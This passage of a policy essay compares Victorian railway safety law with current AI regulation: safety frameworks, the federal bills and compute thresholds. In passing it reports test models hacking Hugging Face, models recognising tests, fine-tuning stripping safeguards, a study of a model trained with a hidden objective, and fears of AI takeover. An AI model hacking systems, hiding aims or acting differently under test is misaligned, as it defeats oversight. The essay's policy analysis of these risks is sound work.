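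The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* allowed the Board to order a company to adopt the block system, interlocking or continuous brakes by a fixed date. The Act did not itself require every train to have an automatic brake. Before issuing an order, the Board had to hear the company and consider how much traffic its line carried. If the company disobeyed, the Board could apply to the Railway and Canal Commission, a tribunal that could enforce the order.

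The Act described what a brake had to do without naming a manufacturer. The brake had to act instantly, apply itself if the connection failed, work on every vehicle, be in daily use and be made of durable materials. John Brunner, an MP who wanted to rely on public opinion, had objected to officials choosing the precise form of equipment. Lord Balfour, who introduced the Bill in the Lords, said that several brakes already in regular use met all the conditions (Hansard). Inventors could still design a better brake, provided it was at least as safe in these respects.

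### Why this disaster changed the law

The number and age of the victims must have mattered. They were mostly from ordinary families, so Wakley had been wrong about whose deaths would move Parliament. But a terrible accident was not enough by itself. In December 1874 a derailment at Shipton-on-Cherwell, near Oxford, killed 34 people on a train without continuous brakes, and Parliament still left the choice of brakes to the companies.

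By 1889 the equipment had improved and many companies had bought it. The Brighton company had published a list of serious accidents that its automatic brake had prevented. Companies that already had the equipment had little to lose from a law requiring it, and some may have welcomed it. Most of the cost would fall on the companies that Balfour called "backward", which had fewer allies than the industry as a whole.

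Parliament also helped companies meet the cost. A company that had to buy equipment under an order could borrow the money by issuing debentures (secured loans) at up to 5 per cent. The new lenders could rank equally with existing ones or even ahead of them, so some of the cost of safer trains could fall on earlier investors. Lord Morley warned that this was a very strong power because it weakened the security of existing lenders. He presumed that only very poor and small railways would use it.

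The failure of the coupling clauses is good evidence that these conditions mattered. Channing and other MPs wanted wagons that workers could couple without stepping between them, and one MP said that a sad number of men died between the buffers every year. In 1856, the inspectors had described the usual coupling as defective. But according to Hansard, Hicks Beach told the Commons that he had met "very large and persistent opposition", and he dropped the clauses. The MP Charles M'Laren blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies.

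Channing then proposed a cheaper version, based on a light coupling and a pole that the Midland company already used. Hicks Beach refused it because he had promised opponents that he would leave couplings out (Hansard). Workers were in real danger and at least one affordable remedy existed, but the deaths happened one at a time, and the expense would have fallen on many owners who had not yet started paying it.

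The Armagh accident probably prompted Parliament to act when it did, but the measures members could agree on depended on how widely proven equipment had spread. The same accident in 1860 might have led only to an angry inquest and another circular.

Compulsion also came later than the date of the Act suggests. In August 1890, fourteen months after the accident, the Board had still not made its brake order for the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. Hicks Beach said the company had promised to comply and that the order would follow shortly (Hansard). In June 1891 Channing, or another MP using the same returns, was asking what would happen if the company failed to obey (Hansard).

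### Two historians of regulation

In 1958 the historian Oliver MacDonagh proposed a pattern for the growth of Victorian regulation, based on the laws protecting emigrants at sea. A scandal exposes some intolerable evil, and Parliament forbids it. The law fails because nobody enforces it, so Parliament appoints inspectors. The inspectors find gaps in the law and ask for more powers, and in time they regulate continuously and with wide discretion. MacDonagh thought this process owed little to political theory.

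Henry Parris, another historian, replied in 1960 that ideas had mattered more. He thought utilitarianism, which judges a law by whether it increases happiness, dominated opinion from about 1830. It could support free markets in one case and state intervention in another. Parris agreed with MacDonagh that inspectors, once appointed, did much to shape new laws and extend their own powers.

The railways fit the end of MacDonagh's pattern better than the beginning. The three systems in the 1889 Act came from the inspectors' accident reports, and a disaster gave ministers the chance to impose them. But Parliament had appointed inspectors in 1840 without first trying and failing to forbid dangerous railways. Not all the inspectors pushed for more power, and Tyler argued against it. The pattern also does not explain why Labouchere asked for wide powers in 1841 and then dropped the request, or why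 his successors went without them for 48 years.

Officials' beliefs better explain the delay. Ministers of both parties and at least one leading inspector thought that government orders would make companies careless. Peel's argument was also utilitarian in Parris's sense, because he accepted that Parliament should act if a precaution would save lives. Hicks Beach met that condition in 1889 by using the accident reports to show which collisions the equipment would have prevented.

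Parris's *Government and the Railways in Nineteenth-Century Britain* has limits here too. Its main chapters stop at 1867, and it covers the period of compulsion in an epilogue. Utilitarianism could have justified either acting in 1867 or waiting until 1889. The price of the equipment and the number of companies that had bought it better explain the date.

### AI companies' safety frameworks

Most leading AI companies have written safety frameworks. In these documents they name the dangerous abilities they will test for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards they will have in place before they develop or release a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

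In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that no one would be helped if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors went ahead. The company argues that if only the careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. Its new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

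Critics think that a promise to pause is worth little if a company drops it when competition makes it hard to keep. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the decision as one reason for a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories also accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

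Anthropic's argument is stronger for pauses than it would be for most railway equipment. When the Brighton company fitted automatic brakes, its own passengers became safer whatever other companies did. If one AI developer pauses and a rival builds the same dangerous model two months later, the public may gain only two months. The argument is much weaker for keeping test models off the internet, hiring people to watch for misconduct or letting outsiders examine the evidence. Those measures reduce the danger from the company's own models, and a company can adopt them while continuing to compete.

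If nobody can safely pause alone, the natural solution is a law that binds everyone. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, took a similar view in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

Anthropic's own proposal for a law is therefore a fair test of its reasoning. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a leaked draft that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judges the draft much weaker than a Bill already before Congress, and thinks it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If Hashim has read the draft correctly, Anthropic has given up a restriction on itself because there was no common rule, but has not asked for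 a common rule of similar strength. A company can, however, sincerely prefer a modest law that passes to a strong one that fails.

### A "morally binding" agreement

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement to strengthen their internal controls, bring in independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

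Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The companies need only aim to hold the board committee's meeting by the January date. No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

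These dates improve on the Board of Trade's 1877 circular, which called for immediate action and then left companies to argue. But the circular did state what a good brake had to do, whereas each AI company will write its own minimum standards, so two companies could keep the agreement with very different protections. If the White House published a common form like the one from 1873, on which each company reported which controls it had and had not adopted, outsiders could at least compare the companies.

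Two weeks before the agreement, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for stronger measures, including binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) (2026), the coalition argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### Rules in force and three proposals in Congress

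California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to report incidents, publish a safety framework and follow it. The law makes a company's promises in its framework legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. If it removes a commitment to pause, it must publish the change and its reasons, and the state cannot then penalise it for failing to pause. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

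The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on putting safety frameworks into practice and publishing them.

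Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and how much power the government would have.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
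|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (discussion draft) |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Standards and approval | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve a model before release | Models must meet standards set by the government |
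| Other powers | | | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; required human oversight; liability for unintended actions against third parties |

None of them would override stronger state laws. In the summer, by contrast, the draft Great American AI Act, from which the first FRONTIER Act came, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

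The FRONTIER Act would leave the regulator in the most awkward position. The regulator could block a dangerous model, but without binding standards the developer could dispute what "dangerous" meant, as the engineers did when Simmons refused to pass the Torksey Viaduct. The MONITOR Act resembles the inspection of new lines, except that a model would need approval, whereas a railway could open unless the Board objected. If the evaluators fell behind, companies would have to wait, which would create strong pressure to hire more evaluators or approve models quickly.

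The SAFE AI Act is closest to the law of 1889, because it could change how a company works before the company has a product to release. Evaluators would test models before the company used them internally, which might have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face hack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require a company to keep people in charge of its research. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

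The Board of Trade could list the qualities of a good brake because several brakes already had them. Regulators could now write similar rules for isolating test models, keeping logs and staffing a monitoring team. A limit on how fast a model's capabilities may grow would be much harder to write, because researchers would first have to agree on how to measure that growth. The wording of a threshold can also cause problems. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A developer that found a more efficient way to train an equally dangerous model could stay below that threshold.

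The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, and the other two Bills have none. If the Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait. The Irish company whose train ran away at Armagh waited more than 14 months for its brake order and hardly changed its trains in that time. AI companies could release several new generations of models in 18 months, so Congress would do better to bring in the simplest requirements first, starting with isolating test models and preserving logs.

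## Differences between railways and AI that limit the comparison

By 1889 the Board of Trade had almost half a century of railway accidents to learn from. Its officers could visit the wreck and work out the cause, and even the worst accidents killed fewer than a hundred people. The AI harms that people fear most would be rarer and far larger, and might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

### Learning from accidents that may happen only once

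Some AI harms do resemble railway accidents. *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us* (Parsons, Rivett and Anderson, 2023) compares railways with self-driving road vehicles. The comparison works well because car crashes happen often enough to count, leave wreckage to examine, and do limited damage each time. Engineers can learn from one crash before they build the next car.

The fear about the most capable AI is that it could take over, and that nobody would then be in a position to act on an accident report, as people could after a railway accident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers, and they think companies are not on track to give such a system the aims they intend. If a company used it to design its successors, the flaw could pass from one generation to the next while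 each became harder for people to understand or stop. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has called for a pause, and said in November that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that a system must prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. They expect that a system with badly wrong aims would usually fail at that stage, leaving time to learn from the failure. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, also warns against basing rules on "fear of the worst outcome one can imagine".

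The disagreement is largely about whether a dangerous system would first fail in small ways that people noticed. The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. Models broke into outside computers and did limited damage, and their developers could learn a good deal from it. But OpenAI's models were still in testing when they hacked Hugging Face, so nobody had yet decided to trust them with outside systems. Models can also recognise some tests, so their good behaviour in minor jobs is less reassuring than a new signalman's. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems strong for a hospital or bank buying AI, but weaker for the AI companies, which already use their own models heavily in research.

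Several years without an AI catastrophe would not settle a disagreement about how likely one is. If one expert puts the chance at 2 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent, the first would give ten years without a catastrophe a probability of about 82 per cent, and the second about 99 per cent. Ten such years would therefore favour the second expert's estimate by only about 1.2 to 1. The Railway Department learned more about rear-end collisions in 17 months because 22 of them occurred in that time.

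This weakens every mechanism that starts after the harm, including accident reports, investigations and damages. These remain useful for smaller incidents, and reports of near misses become more valuable because they may be the only evidence available. Safety also has to depend more on examination before release.

Railway inspectors learned their trade on ordinary faults such as missing signals and loose fences. AI examiners would benefit from similar practice, but they would get very little if they could act only against disasters. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft law that Anthropic has proposed would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Armagh collision would have met that test, but the fall of the Dee Bridge,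 which killed five people, would not.

### Models that can be copied

A railway line stayed where the company had built it, so the Board could send an officer back. An AI model is a file, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Ansari finds that further training by a user can remove the controls inside a model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. None of the twenty mechanisms in that study was adequate against a capable state running the model for itself. Even if a developer keeps its weights private, thieves can still steal them. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that can replace top researchers, and maybe the weights too.

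An order to withdraw a model works only while the developer controls the copies. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because customers reached them through services that the company could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have affected copies already downloaded. For a model with published weights, the examination before release is the last one that can keep the model from the public, so it has to cover what the model could do once strangers have removed its safeguards. For a model whose weights stay private, the examiner should also check how well the company protects them from theft.

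Foreign suppliers also limit the comparison. Parliament could make rules for every passenger line in Britain, and a foreign company could not avoid them by running a railway from abroad. In July 2026 the American AI industry argued over possible limits on Chinese and other open-weight models (models whose weights are published). Masnick (2026) describes an open letter against such limits, organised by Nvidia, that OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign at first. The limits were under discussion because safety rules for American developers do not bind developers in China. Compulsory equipment would be a weaker remedy for AI than it was for railways unless several countries required it.

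AI models are easier to regulate in one respect because they can be copied. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can correct a fault for all its customers in a day. Railway companies had to replace their cast-iron bridges one at a time, and some were still in use decades after the Dee collapse. However, a bad update to a model can also reach every customer in a day.

### Measuring what needs inspection

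The Railway Department could use miles of track to work out how much it had to inspect. Investment was a poor guide because companies abandoned so many planned lines, but anyone could measure track once a company had laid it.

Lawmakers have used computing power as AI's equivalent of railway mileage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic then disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed this to rapid progress in methods. Four days earlier, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*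 (2026). Kaplan said only "most", so the strongest Claude models may have used more. Sacks may therefore have been right about some models, but outsiders had no way to check.

Better training methods and data can improve AI substantially even if nobody builds another data centre. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, so the computing power needed for a given ability fell by nearly half every year. These experiments were tiny by industry standards. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help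 more in larger training runs, so the gains at the frontier could be bigger.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan mainly objects that this measure misses everything a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when the developer rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined index of abilities, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

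A developer could also manipulate its loss figure, whereas a railway company could not have made its track look shorter than it was. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) summarises Kaplan's argument that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, and so stay within a limit, because customers do not pay for a low loss.

Tests of finished models avoid these problems but have their own. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that AI has no scale on which each extra point means the same improvement, in the way that each extra degree Celsius means the same extra heat. Tests hard enough for the best models are also running out. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks lasting "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. An inspector who wants to rule out a dangerous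 ability needs an upper limit on what a model can do, and a test like that gives only a lower limit.

Computing power is still useful for deciding which companies to watch, since Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but it is much less useful for deciding which of their models to inspect. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs and blames reliance on the higher one for leaving the Hugging Face hack outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If McCandlish is right, a wider definition of an incident would not have been enough to bring the hack under the law. International agreements face the same difficulty. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN notes that many proposals for them rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and asks whether smaller,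 unmonitored clusters are already enough to be dangerous.

### Forty-nine years and one year

Britain made railway brakes compulsory 49 years after it set up its first railway safety office. Lifland and colleagues all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

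Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's finding in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but both numbers are uncertain. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were.

The forecasters have also been wrong before, in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75 per cent. In the summer of 2026, even their most aggressive model put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's work at less than 4 per cent. Many people remain sceptical of the new dates. But if the forecasters are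 right about what is coming and it takes ten times as long as they expect, governments would still have only about eleven years, less than a quarter of the time Parliament took.

The parts of railway oversight that took decades are the hardest to copy for AI. Companies reported on their brakes for eleven years before the law compelled them to fit better ones, and a similar wait for AI could last longer than the period in which the rules would matter. Other parts were quick. The Railway Commissioners wrote to every company about its iron bridges within a month of the Dee collapse, and an inspector could get a line's opening postponed for a month as soon as he had reported. The iron commission's research took about two years.

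Developers can also slow their own work, which gives oversight more time. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. Six weeks is about as long as the Board's postponements of railway openings, but Anthropic judged for itself how long it needed.

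### Who has the expertise

The Royal Engineers knew little about running trains, but they understood bridges and earthworks and could learn the rest from published science. Britain's AI Security Institute gives the government some comparable expertise. But the best models, and much of the most important knowledge about frontier AI, are unpublished.

Kaplan's figures show how far Anthropic's private models are ahead of its released ones. Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scores 179.4 on the company's index. According to 机器之心, an internal model from September scored 181.8, and one from November reached 186.3. If government testers see a model only when it is ready for customers, the company may already have a stronger one.

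METR had unusually good access when it studied the pace of Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This worry is reasonable but had no close equivalent on the railways. When the Board printed an inspector's criticism of a signal, it wanted other companies to copy the remedy. But if an AI evaluator published everything it learned about a training method, a careless developer might use it to build a more dangerous model.

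Publishing a few well-chosen numbers carries less risk and can still be very useful. Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November, while admitting that they would show competitors where the company stood. Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, pointed out that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known this from public tests. Experts have not yet settled what it means, since the improvement in OpenAI's ability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

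The concentration of expertise in AI companies strengthens the case for compulsory returns and a legal right of entry over occasional visits by generalists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes embedding evaluators from several independent organisations, with access like that of the company's own risk assessment staff. These evaluators would learn far more than a visiting inspector could, but their access would depend on the company's goodwill unless a law protected it.

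### Steamboats, meat and motor cars

Railways are only one possible comparison. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* uses several others to criticise SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill.

From 1838, American steamboats needed a certificate of inspection, but the law did not define a safe boiler and required only "suitable" lifeboats. Local judges appointed the inspectors and could not choose anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which ruled out many of the people who understood the vessels. In 1852, 33 days after a steamboat fire on the Hudson killed at least seventy people, Congress added boiler tests, detailed construction standards and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement remained patchy. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a central inspection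 service in 1871.

Britain began regulating railways with central inspectors who had few powers, and the United States began regulating steamboats with a compulsory certificate that had no agreed standard behind it, and neither arrangement was enough. Congress imposed detailed technical rules on steamboats within 14 years, so such rules did not have to take the 49 years that Parliament took.

The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is closer to the idea of embedded evaluators, because it put federal inspectors inside slaughterhouses continuously. The biggest meatpackers came to support it once they saw that inspection would restore customers' confidence and that taxpayers would pay for it. The article warns that inspectors who work closely with a company may come to share its outlook. It suggests copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at nuclear plants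 but report to administrators elsewhere.

Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and others can report safety problems. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported promptly. This protection is similar to the privilege that Parliament gave some railway returns in 1842. But aviation has the same advantage as the railways, since millions of similar flights produce a steady supply of small mistakes to study.

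The article's example of too much regulation is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind and did not repeal the flag rule until 1896, by which time engineers had developed much lighter cars. Critics have blamed the Act for Britain's loss of its early lead in motor vehicles.

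Parliament passed the Red Flag Act, which restricted road vehicles, only two years before the second collision at Walton Junction, where a railway company had ignored an inspector's advice. People can therefore cite Victorian Britain as an example of either too much or too little regulation of new technology. Railway companies were among those who saw road vehicles as a threat, so the difference in treatment may have depended more on who had influence than on which machines were dangerous.

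The main objection to historical analogies is that people tend to choose them after they have reached a conclusion. Choosing railways already favours the case for learning by experience, because their accidents were obvious and passengers became much safer. Asbestos would support a gloomier conclusion. A British factory inspector warned about its dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. Victims fell ill years after breathing in the dust, and there was no accident to investigate.

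### Evidence that a mechanism would transfer

To avoid choosing an analogy for convenience, one can ask why a mechanism worked in its original setting and whether the same conditions hold for AI. Inspection on the Ballynahinch branch worked because the officers knew what a good signal looked like, the company could not earn fares until it had satisfied them, and passengers would use the same line that the officers had seen. AI testers have few agreed standards, and a developer can benefit from a model internally while waiting for approval and alter it afterwards. An inspection law for AI would have to address these differences before anyone could expect it to work as the railway law did.

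Better evidence would come from trying the mechanism on AI and defining success beforehand. For incident reports, a useful result would be that a regulator learns of a fault the press had missed and a second developer fixes the same fault because of the report. The number of reports alone would be weak evidence, since it could rise because models had become more dangerous or companies more honest. Comparing states will not help much either, because the California and New York laws cover largely the same companies and models.

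Researchers can test AI inspection directly by planting a fault in a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, though the experiment was small, the fault was planted, and a more capable model might hide its aims better.

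A regulator could repeat the exercise every year with new models and new faults, without telling the testers which models were faulty. If testers with full access began to miss most of the faults, the regulator should stop treating a passed inspection as a reason to allow a release, however well inspection worked for railways.
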